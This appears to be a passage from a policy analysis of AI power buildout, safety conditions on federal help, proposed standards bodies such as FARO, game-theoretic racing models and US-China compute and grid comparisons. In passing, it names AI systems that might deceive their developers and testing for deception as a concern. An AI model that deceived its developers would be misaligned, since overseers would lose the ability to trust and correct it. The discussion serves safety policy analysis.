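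IFP's reasoning resembles Google DeepMind's idea of structural risk. IFP argues that American developers are "locked in a race with each other", so a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind. No company can fix that alone. But if they all need help with power, and must all meet the same security standard to get it, none of them falls behind the others by complying.

The government already attaches similar conditions to other subsidies. Chipmakers that receive money under the CHIPS and Science Act must agree not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the rules. For AI, IFP would begin with existing federal security standards, including those for defense contractors that handle sensitive information. It thinks these are insufficient, so it also wants government experts to screen staff,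 protect chip shipments and stage test attacks on the data centers.

IFP complained that Biden's order did too little to speed up permits, excluded gas power, and set security terms that were too weak. Trump's order partly addressed the first two complaints and removed the security terms altogether.

IFP's conditions address theft but not how fast companies develop more capable models. Better security could slightly ease the pressure to move quickly, because a developer has less reason to rush if its rivals cannot catch up by stealing its work. But the zones would cover only companies that chose to build in them.

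Other groups would attach different conditions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wants a European law requiring each member state to set up zones with faster, uniform rules on data centers, energy and security. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes terms on renewable energy, the grid and household bills. A government that tried to satisfy everyone could end up with a list as long as Biden's. AI safety would then be one item among many, and each added condition would give developers another reason to build elsewhere.

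### How FARO would work

FARO, the standards body Google proposed in June 2026, fits the version of this case in which energy and safety rules are separate. Google would require any company that has developed a frontier model to join. As a temporary test, it suggests counting a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. By the earlier arithmetic, a 1 GW data center could perform that many operations in under two days, and a 20 MW one in three months. The long-term test would be whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

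The process would have five steps:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework that sets risk thresholds, security measures for its model weights and a plan for serious incidents.
2. Before it releases a significantly new model, it attests to FARO that it followed the framework and tested the model properly.
3. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer did what the framework promised, using a fixed set of documents.
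4. The developer can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finishes the report, which goes to FARO in confidence.
5. Once FARO has technical standards, auditors could test the models themselves against them.

Until the last step, auditors would hold each developer mainly to rules it wrote itself. It is also unclear how much of the process would be compulsory. Google compares FARO to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, introduced the plan with the phrase "independent, voluntary audits". He added that it would keep people safe "without impacting progress".

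Google's paper covers electricity in the next chapter, among policies for everyday AI, and does not mention FARO there. Its electricity policies would be easy to connect to FARO, though. Google names the Energy Department as one of three possible supervisors for FARO, and the same department runs the loan office whose powers Google wants Congress to expand. Google also suggests the grid's reliability regulator, an industry-funded body under federal supervision, as a model for FARO.

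Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that regulated companies would help fund FARO, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. He is especially worried that the board would have to weigh safety against speed in a global race. He argues that a regulator needs to be able to delay a system when the evidence is incomplete, which is harder if speed is a national priority. He also thinks that presenting Google's infrastructure as a national project makes the public's interest hard to distinguish from the company's.

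Gondwe does not reject FARO, but he would give public-interest members a majority on its board, make its funding a legal duty, publish summaries of its audits and limit job moves between FARO and the companies. These changes would make FARO more independent, but it would still have no authority over electricity unless Congress granted it.

### From FARO to a body without the government

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a stricter plan in July for a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Most of its board would be independent. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him: "Initially, frontier labs would voluntarily share models with the standards body". The body would have up to 30 days to review each model before release. If the tests worked well, models from any country would have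 to pass them to be sold in the United States. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit their models. He wanted the body running by the end of the year because he thought artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away".

A 30-day review would give testers time to find problems, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the industry. If every release comes 30 days later, the time between releases stays the same, because developers can train the next model during the review.

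In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) had already reported OpenAI's confirmation that the three were working together. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reported that the White House had told the companies to find an industry consensus before it got involved.

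The new body would set incident-reporting rules and auditor qualifications, which overlaps with much of FARO. But Google had put federal supervision at the center of FARO. A private body without that supervision has no permits, land or loans to offer, so it could not make support for new power conditional on safety even if its members wanted to.

### The autumn debate on pace

These plans mostly concern how companies test models before release. Amodei went further in his September essay and called for a slower pace of frontier development. Alberto reported that Hassabis was among the company heads who supported it.

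Google's formal commitments since then are narrower. In late September, it and other large AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the signers agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. None of these steps limits how quickly a company may train its next model.

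In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to some independent testing and to shutting systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Google may have had reasons unrelated to pace, and the declaration remained open to new signers.

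*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies, including Google, and finds many proposals but no clear rules. California has come closer to a rule on the pace of AI development. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November. Under them, the state would require independent testing throughout training, could order an emergency shutdown, and could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, but they would let a government restrain the most worrying kind of development without restricting the power supply.

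### Can a company support both?

Anthropic has asked for 50 GW of power and for slower frontier AI development. The two requests are compatible if a rule slowing development limits how companies use their chips and leaves them free to buy more.

How well that works depends on the rule. Suppose a developer's power supply grows from 1 GW to 4 GW while a law caps any single training run at 5 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly what 1 GW can do in 90 days. Without the cap, the developer's largest 90-day run could be four times as large. With the cap, it could use the extra power to serve customers. But it could also finish a run of the permitted size in about 23 days and do sixteen a year instead of four, and better methods would make each new model more capable. To slow development, a rule would also have to limit the total computing power used for training, or how soon one model could follow another.

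A developer with 4 GW of expensive chips would also have more reason than one with 1 GW to lobby against the cap or look for loopholes. Combining new power with safety limits is therefore more credible if the limits come first. Much of what Google wants, such as reactors and interstate lines, would not deliver power until the 2030s, so Congress has time to write the rules before then.

Google avoids this tension because its formal proposals do not limit pace. It can consistently ask for both more power and annual audits, since the audits it describes would not stop anyone from training a larger model. If Google adopted Amodei's position as company policy, it would have to say which uses of the new power it would give up.

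### What a condition would have to specify

A government can bargain for safety conditions only with help it can refuse to give. The table sorts some of the help developers want by how much leverage it gives the government.

| Help | Can the government refuse it to one developer? | Can it take the help back? |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of federal land | Yes | Yes, by ending the lease |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Yes | Partly, by demanding early repayment |
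| Priority for scarce equipment | Yes | No, once the equipment arrives |
| Faster environmental review for everyone | Only if Congress writes in an exception | No, once the project is built |
| New interstate line | Hardly, because it serves the whole region | No |

Google's largest requests are in the last two rows. Congress could hardly block a power line over one AI company's failed audit, since homes and hospitals would use the line too. Loans offer more leverage, but the borrower would usually be a utility or a reactor builder, so any safety terms would have to bind the AI company through its contract to buy the power.

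The terms would also have to bind the company, not just the site with the federal lease. Otherwise, a developer could run its riskiest training somewhere else. Trump's order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW for AI, but a 20 MW site could train a model past Google's temporary threshold in three months. The terms would also need to state what happens when a model fails a test, which Biden's lease terms did not specify.

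Somebody has to check compliance, and an electricity meter shows only that a data center is busy, not whether it is training a model or serving customers. Biden assigned the evaluations to the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Asianet Newsable, some people planning the new industry body doubt that the center has the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Private auditors could help, though under Google's plan they would at first read documents rather than test models. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies would work better for a condition on training, because the evaluators could see what the chips were doing.

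Developers might also refuse the deal. Most simply, they could build on private land in the United States and lose only the federal help. IFP warned that a clean-power requirement could push them abroad, to the Gulf states already courting them. But a company that builds abroad still wants American chips, and IFP notes that it risks tighter export controls.

Many developers would probably accept a 30-day safety review to get a permit years sooner. They would be less willing to accept a cap on training, because it would reduce the value of the electricity they were bargaining for. A cap would therefore work better as a law for every developer in the country than as a condition of federal help.

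## Does more computing power lead developers to spend less on safety?

Two formal models, published ten years apart, help show when developers with more compute would hurry and when they would be careful. In both, developers trying to win a race decide how much to spend on safety, knowing that their rivals are doing the same.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

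A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds the rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower, whose enmity is *e*, then decides whether to overtake.

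1. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is its expected score.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking is better when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the follower has a reason to overtake it by being reckless. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. This matches the paper's formula, which the table applies to a few cases.

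| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to win, which would earn it 0.1. It would earn the same amount by letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), so it has no reason to overtake.

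The percentages are more useful for comparing rows. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real company's lead or enmity on these scales. Doubling the lead improves safety exactly as much as halving the enmity. If a buildout doubled America's lead and the speeches in favor of it doubled the enmity, as in the fourth row, safety would be no better than before.

### Which lead, and whose enmity

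The front-runner's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. Suppose an American company leads a second American company by 0.05 and a Chinese one by 0.2, and every team's enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Faster permits then add 0.1 to the capability of each American company. The leader's lead over the Chinese company grows to 0.3, but its lead over the second American company stays at 0.05, so its safety is still 0.1.

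This is the main objection, based on the model, to relying on a buildout that serves every American laboratory. It is weaker if American companies mind losing to each other much less than a Chinese company minds losing to them. Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity to keep the model simple, but the calculation above also works for each rival separately. If the second American company has an enmity of 0.1 and the Chinese company has an enmity of 1, the American company would tolerate a safety level of up to 0.5 from the leader, and the Chinese company only 0.2. The Chinese company then limits the leader's safety, and widening the lead over China from 0.2 to 0.3 raises that limit to 0.3. Anyone who expects a national lead to make AI safer is in effect assuming something like this difference in enmity.

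In the calculation, only the follower's enmity matters. If an American company is ahead, its safety depends on how much its rivals would mind an American win, not on how Americans feel about China. Race language in Washington would then do harm mainly by convincing people in Beijing that an American victory would be terrible for them. It might have little effect on the rivalry between American companies, and could even reduce it slightly if they came to see themselves as on the same side.

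Whether a general buildout changes the leads also depends on how compute translates into capability, which the model does not specify. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, doubling everyone's compute leaves the leads unchanged, but if capability rises in proportion to compute, it doubles them.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum equal to the teams' enmity, and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A shortage of grid connections now favors companies like Google that can buy their own power plants. Ending it could keep more companies in the race.

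Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make a race more dangerous. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know how close the race is gains less, on average, by taking risks. Gigawatt data centers make this ignorance hard to preserve, since outsiders can estimate a site's compute from satellite images and permits. But they warn that secrecy can also hinder the trust that would reduce enmity.

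### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

*Racing to the Precipice* takes each team's capability as given, so neither the price nor the supply of electricity can affect what teams do in its model. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy compute and divide it between making their systems perform better and making them safe. A developer is more likely to win the better its system performs compared with its rivals' systems. A disaster harms every developer, whoever causes it.

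A system that performs better may also be harder to make safe. The extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one is known as the "safety tax". The model has two main equations:

- performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

B and A measure how productive a developer is at performance work and safety work, respectively. β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve as the developer spends more compute on them. The number θ measures the safety tax. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

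Jensen and colleagues found that if the developers are identical, making compute more expensive makes the outcome safer only when θ is greater than α/β. If θ is smaller, cheaper compute makes the outcome safer. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its abstract and equations match the version given here.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). The table shows the effect of doubling compute for a developer that starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, if α and β are both 0.5.

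| Safety tax (θ) | Change in the odds | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | × 1 | 80% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 74% |

In the last row, the developer spends twice as much compute on safety as before but is less safe, because its system has become harder to control faster than its safety work has improved. A company can therefore truthfully report a growing safety budget while its products become more dangerous.

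Real developers would also change how they divide their compute. To account for this, Jensen and colleagues searched numerically for the point where no developer could do better by changing its plan, and found the same threshold.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial safety tax is probably the more likely case. For example, a self-driving car that can handle both highways and city streets is more useful than one limited to highways, but harder to make safe. But buyers will refuse a car that crashes, so the tax may be small or even negative where customers insist on safety. The paper also cites a 2022 study of language models that found helpfulness and harmlessness improving at similar rates as the models grew. This is mildly encouraging, but making a chatbot decline harmful requests is much easier than controlling a system that might deceive its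 developers.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government can also help only one developer, for instance by leasing it federal land. The effects depend on how much help the government gives and to whom.

| Who gets cheaper compute | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| One developer, at close to no cost | Safer |
| One of two equal developers, at a moderate discount | Less safe, unless the safety tax is low |
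| The more productive developer, at half price | The best choice if the safety tax is moderately high, but worse than no subsidy if it is very high |
| A developer that thinks safety is much harder than its rival does | Safer than helping the rival, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| A developer that is only somewhat more cautious | Often less safe |

A huge subsidy to one developer leaves the others barely able to compete, so the favored developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its subsidized compute on safety. Under a moderate subsidy, all the developers keep competing and have a reason to compete harder. Jensen and colleagues warn against generalizing from the extreme case to ordinary policies.

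The last two rows matter because a government might want to reward the company that seems most responsible. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues instead defined a cautious developer as one that would suffer more from a disaster. Under that definition, subsidizing the less cautious developer was safer in many settings. That developer cuts more corners when it falls behind, and a subsidy relieves the pressure, while the more cautious one stays fairly careful anyway.

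Most of Google's requests would help all American developers, so the result for identical developers fits them best. Google's purchases of power plants resemble the moderate discount, except that Google pays for them itself and its rivals are making similar deals.

These results come from testing many combinations of numbers on a computer. Jensen and colleagues call them robust observations about the model and do not claim to have proved them.

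### Price and waiting time

Energy policy could change the price of compute or how much of it developers can get. Its effect on the price is small, because electricity makes up only about 7% of the annual cost of a 1 GW data center in Epoch AI's model. That share would be 4.5% if servers lasted only three years, with a total annual cost of about $13 billion, and 8.5% if they lasted seven, with a total of about $7 billion. The estimate assumes that the site takes all its power from the grid, and generating power on site would probably cost more.

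If a policy halved the price of electricity, compute would cost about 3.5% less, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy 3.6% more of it. Even with the heavy safety tax in the table above (θ = 2), the developer's chance of avoiding disaster would fall only from 80% to 79.7%, compared with 74% if its compute doubled.

A 1 GW site costs about $660 million a month, excluding electricity, while its electricity costs about $590 million a year. A company with its chips already installed would therefore gain more from connecting to the grid one month earlier than from a year of free power.

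Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI. This may be getting harder, since Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that delivery times for gas turbines have stretched toward seven years. Faster permits would not shorten those delivery times.

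The small share of electricity in the budget therefore understates how much energy policy could matter in the model. A developer that cannot connect a data center behaves as if extra compute were extremely expensive. Economists call the most it would pay for one more unit of compute the "shadow price". A faster connection lowers the shadow price sharply even if the electricity bill barely changes. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, which means customers would have bought more compute at the going price.

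The condition that Jensen and colleagues found therefore applies to permitting as well as to prices. Faster grid connections make the race more dangerous if the safety tax is high and safer if it is low. When compute is scarce, safety tests use chips that could be training models or serving paying customers. More compute eases that tradeoff for a developer, but it also lets its rivals improve their systems faster.

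### Who gets the next gigawatt

How much a new gigawatt speeds up the race also depends on what companies use it for. Final training runs take only a small part of OpenAI's compute and, according to Ostrovsky, less than a quarter of research and development compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

Google has explained its priorities for compute more clearly than the amounts it allocates. When an analyst on the same call asked Pichai how he divided scarce compute among the company's projects, he said Google starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". It then considers its long-range plans for Search, YouTube and its cloud business. Three months earlier, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's finance chief also listed frontier models first among the uses of its investment in compute, followed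 by Google's own services, cloud customers and smaller ventures.

Pichai repeated the point in a podcast interview in October. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's frontier research gets compute first, even though this can limit cloud sales in the short run, and that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, partly blames "poor compute allocation" for what it considers Google DeepMind's decline, and thinks Google Cloud has benefited. SemiAnalysis is judging from outside the company, and Pichai has a reason to reassure investors that Google is serious about frontier AI.

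If Pichai's account is right, extra electricity for Google would most immediately affect its customers, since its own laboratory already gets what it needs first. The new power would still affect the race, because some of those customers are Google's rivals. Pichai said that frontier AI laboratories were among the companies that wanted to install Google's specialized AI chips (TPUs) in their own data centers. Google Cloud also rents out TPUs and graphics processors. A gigawatt for Google Cloud could thus narrow Google's own lead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead makes the leader less careful about safety.

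The effect on Google DeepMind would come later. Google decides two to three years ahead how much compute to build, and its researchers presumably say they need more when they expect more to be available.

Customer use is growing fast. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 developers and businesses ran nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute through Google's AI models, more than four times the rate a year before. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. This growth supports the argument that much of the buildout serves ordinary use, but token counts don't show how much compute was used, because newer chips and models need less compute per token.

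None of these figures measures how much compute goes to safety. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a laboratory with twice the compute does twice the safety work.

### Shorter safety tests

There is some evidence that competition has cut into safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave people to test its new models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, and sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests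 in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The report describes one company at one time, and the people who spoke to the newspaper may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons. The testers said the work was less thorough, which is harder to dismiss than the shorter testing time. Shorter tests are not always worse, since companies can automate some checks and learn from testing earlier models.

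The report that OpenAI cut testing to keep up with close rivals fits *Racing to the Precipice* well. All three rivals named in the report are American, which counts against the idea that a longer lead over China would by itself make developers more cautious.

The report provides much less evidence about electricity. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so OpenAI almost certainly had far more compute when it tested o3 than when it tested GPT-4. The extra compute evidently did not lead to longer tests. But OpenAI's rivals were also much stronger in 2025 than in 2023, and competition alone could explain the change. Showing that compute made OpenAI less careful would require knowing what it would have done with the same rivals but less compute.

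### What the models leave out

Both models leave out time. Developers choose once, and one of them wins. Faster permits mainly change when compute arrives, and the argument that a lead improves safety depends on developers pausing to use it, so neither model can fully represent either side of the debate. Armstrong and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues both suggest adding time. The second model also fixes the number of developers, although cheaper or more plentiful compute might bring in new ones.

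Jensen and colleagues treat compute as the only input, but safety work also needs skilled people and time. If extra chips do little for safety because there are too few researchers to use them, α is small. With β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the threshold α/β falls from 1 to 0.2, so cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous even when the safety tax is low. A company could raise α without new power lines by training more safety researchers or automating their work, and a government could help pay for both.

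Both models also assume that winning is what matters. Real AI companies can do well in second or third place, because customers buy from several of them. A profitable company has less to lose from a rival's success, which amounts to lower enmity. A buildout that helped several companies earn a steady income could make them compete less intensely, but it could also persuade them that the prize for coming first was even larger.

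Neither model includes a regulator, but it is easy to add one to *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose the law requires every team to have a safety level of at least 0.5, inspectors can check it, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The follower cannot cut its safety below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own to 0.6 without any risk that the follower will overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5 and no law, the leader's safety was 0.2. Under the law, enmity no longer matters, because even a follower that hates the thought of losing can't win by cutting its safety below the minimum. This fails if the closest rival is in a country where the law does not apply, because the leader then has to worry about that rival's enmity again.

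## Does electricity decide the AI contest between the United States and China?

How careful the leading American developer can be depends partly on how close its Chinese rivals are. Strong evidence shows that China is adding electricity far faster than the United States. People who bring up this growth usually argue that it will let China catch up in AI or even win. That doesn't follow, because electricity is no use to an AI developer without advanced chips, and China is short of those.

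### Power plants and power lines

The table gives recent yearly figures for both countries. The Chinese figures come from the China Electricity Council, an industry body, as reported in Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* and GMT8 Press' *In 2025, China's investment in power grid construction projects increased by 5.1%* (2026). The American figure for power plants is approximate because it is based on Anthropic's estimate that China added about ten times as much as the United States in 2024. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), an advocacy group, took the American figure for lines from federal regulators.

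| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New generating capacity | 550 GW (2025) | About 40 GW (2024) |
| New high-voltage lines | 47,500 km, at 220 kilovolts or more (2025) | 1,430 km, at 345 kilovolts or more (2024) |

The gap in power output is smaller than the gap in generating capacity. Wind and solar farms make up about 80% of what China added, or more than 430 GW according to the Chinese government, and they seldom run at full power. In 2024, American solar panels ran at 23% of capacity on average and wind turbines at 34%, according to the White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity*. At those rates, China's new wind and solar farms would supply an average of 100 to 150 GW. They may supply less, because western China already produces more renewable power than it can use, according to the Oman Observer's *How China powers its electric cars and high-speed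 trains*.

The same discount applies to US capacity. The White House calculates that, at past completion rates, projects waiting for a grid connection would add about 200 GW by 2030 but produce only 58 GW on average. China's wind and solar additions in a single year therefore produce roughly twice as much power on average as those US projects may deliver by 2030.

China also has more spare generating capacity than the United States. David Fishman, who studies China's power industry, told Fortune (2025) that the country's reserve margin (generating capacity beyond what peak demand requires) has never fallen below 80 to 100%. American regional grids typically have a margin of about 15%. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, three times what all the world's data centers will need at that point, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *China Is Winning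 the Electricity Race So Far*.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's larger total electricity output is little evidence of an advantage in AI. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and the country has less per person than the United States. This is a good objection to comparisons of total output, but it doesn't rule out an advantage from China's spare capacity.

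Waiting times are harder to compare. Large data centers in Virginia reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to Miller's 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. On China, he says only that it builds large power plants and data centers "on rapid timelines". Anthropic's figure of three to six months is for Chinese construction permits, not grid connections. China is probably much faster, but we can't tell by how much from these figures. The Carnegie Endowment finds that AI data center projects still move faster in the United States than in most other countries.

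### Where the 80-fold figure comes from

Porat's reported claim that China built 80 times more transmission capacity than the United States in ten years probably comes from a November 2020 study, *Macro Grids in the Mainstream* (McCalley and Zhang, 2020). The study counted only interregional transmission, meaning lines that join areas whose grids are otherwise planned and run separately. It included lines completed since 2014 and lines likely to be completed soon because developers were already securing permits and land. China had 260 GW of these lines, about 87 times the 3 GW in the United States, and Europe had 44 GW, according to Iowa State University (2020), where McCalley teaches.

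The claim grew broader as people repeated it. *To compete with China on AI we need a lot more power*, a 2024 Washington Post opinion article, applied it to AI. The article kept the restriction to interregional lines but described China as having "built" 80 times as much, although the study also counted unfinished lines. The summary of Porat's talk in *Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism, Data Centers* omits the word "interregional" and changes the period to the last ten years. Porat may have been more precise than the summary.

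Other data also show that China has built a great deal of transmission. According to S&P Global, four more ultra-high-voltage lines opened in 2025, bringing the total to 46 and the capacity between provinces to 370 GW. The Henan government's *Nation's annual power use hits new milestone* (2026) gives a national target of 420 GW by 2030. But these figures include older lines and measure capacity between provinces instead of regions, so they can't be used to confirm the ratio. ACORE's *Macro Grid Initiative Competitiveness Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the same 3 GW figure for the United States, but takes it from McCalley and Zhang.

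The exact multiple depends heavily on the tiny American number. One more 3 GW line in the United States would have halved the ratio to 43. The mileage of new lines is just as unstable:

| American figure that China's 2025 total is divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 888 miles in 2024, as regulators later revised it | 33 |
| 322 miles in 2024, as they first reported it | 92 |
| 55 miles in 2023 | 537 |

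All three ratios are too high because the Chinese count starts at a lower voltage. Porat's number is therefore about right for interregional lines in the period McCalley and Zhang studied, but their work doesn't support applying it to all transmission.

Lack of money doesn't explain why the United States lags China in long transmission lines. American utilities spend nearly $80 billion a year on transmission and local distribution, according to the White House, and China invested 640 billion yuan (about $92 billion) in its grid in 2025. The two totals may not cover quite the same things, but the difference in spending is far smaller than the difference in long lines. One reason is that American utilities build mostly within their own territories. Such projects account for 98% of the line mileage that entered service between 2016 and 2024, according to a draft of the Department of Energy's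 *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026). McCalley and Zhang estimate that an interregional line takes 7.5 to 13 years to plan and build.

Long transmission lines also matter less for AI than for the rest of the economy. China needs them because much of its wind, sun and hydropower is in the west, far from its eastern cities. Golden's *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics* describes one line that carries 12 GW 3,293 km from Xinjiang to Anhui. Developers can often avoid the need for such lines by building data centers near power plants. Inner Mongolia has more than 100 data centers open or in development. American developers have also spread out from Virginia in search of power.

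### Why China's power can't replace chips

Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, treats computing power, skilled people and electricity as separate inputs to AI. In his assessment, the United States is far ahead in computing power, China is ahead in electricity, and the American lead in people is shrinking. It helps to keep the inputs apart because a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For chips and power, the relationship is roughly:

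usable compute = the smaller of (chips a country has) and (chips it can power)

China can power far more chips than it has. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Large American sites run 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that rate, and allowing for cooling, China's chips would draw about 3 GW. Even if Chinese data centers were half as efficient, they would need about 6 GW, or 1% of the generating capacity that China added in 2025.

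Estimates of each country's share of the world's AI compute are rough. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If Parrack is right that America has about nine times as much compute as China, China's share is about 8%. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes 15%. Some of the difference may come from how researchers count chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

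The gap in new chips is much wider. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told senators that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 1 to 2% as much computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith wants tighter export controls, but the estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. Miller cites a similar median forecast, which puts China's capacity for advanced chips below 5% of the West's in both 2026 and 2027. Huawei also depends on other countries for parts. Miller says it gets most or all of its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, from South Korea, and most or all of its processors are chips smuggled from Taiwan.

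Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, argued that none of this need stop China, because it could wire together four or ten times as many weaker chips and run them on cheap power. This would require plenty of weaker chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei will make 300,000 to 600,000 of its flagship chips this year, each slightly worse for training than the H20, a cut-down chip Nvidia designed for China. Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another, but to match an American laboratory they would have to pool their chips more than any American company does. Qian accepts that cheap electricity helps China run inefficient chips but thinks it can't make up for China's lack of advanced ones.

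A large part of China's compute also depends on access that other governments can restrict. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented cloud computing supplies two-fifths of China's compute. The two shares come from different counts and may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

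China's electricity would matter much more if China could buy American chips freely. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far better than anything Huawei can make in quantity. None had arrived by April 2026, perhaps because Beijing didn't want them. Miller warned that large sales would undermine America's lead in computing power. Allowing those sales could hurt the United States more than being slow to approve power lines.

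Miller cites a 2023 estimate that 47% of the world's leading AI researchers came from China but only 28% worked there, while the United States employed 42%. He thinks fewer Chinese researchers now move to America, and that attracting them is the easiest way for the government to help. Qian is less worried. She cites research on 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

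### Is power the limit for American developers?

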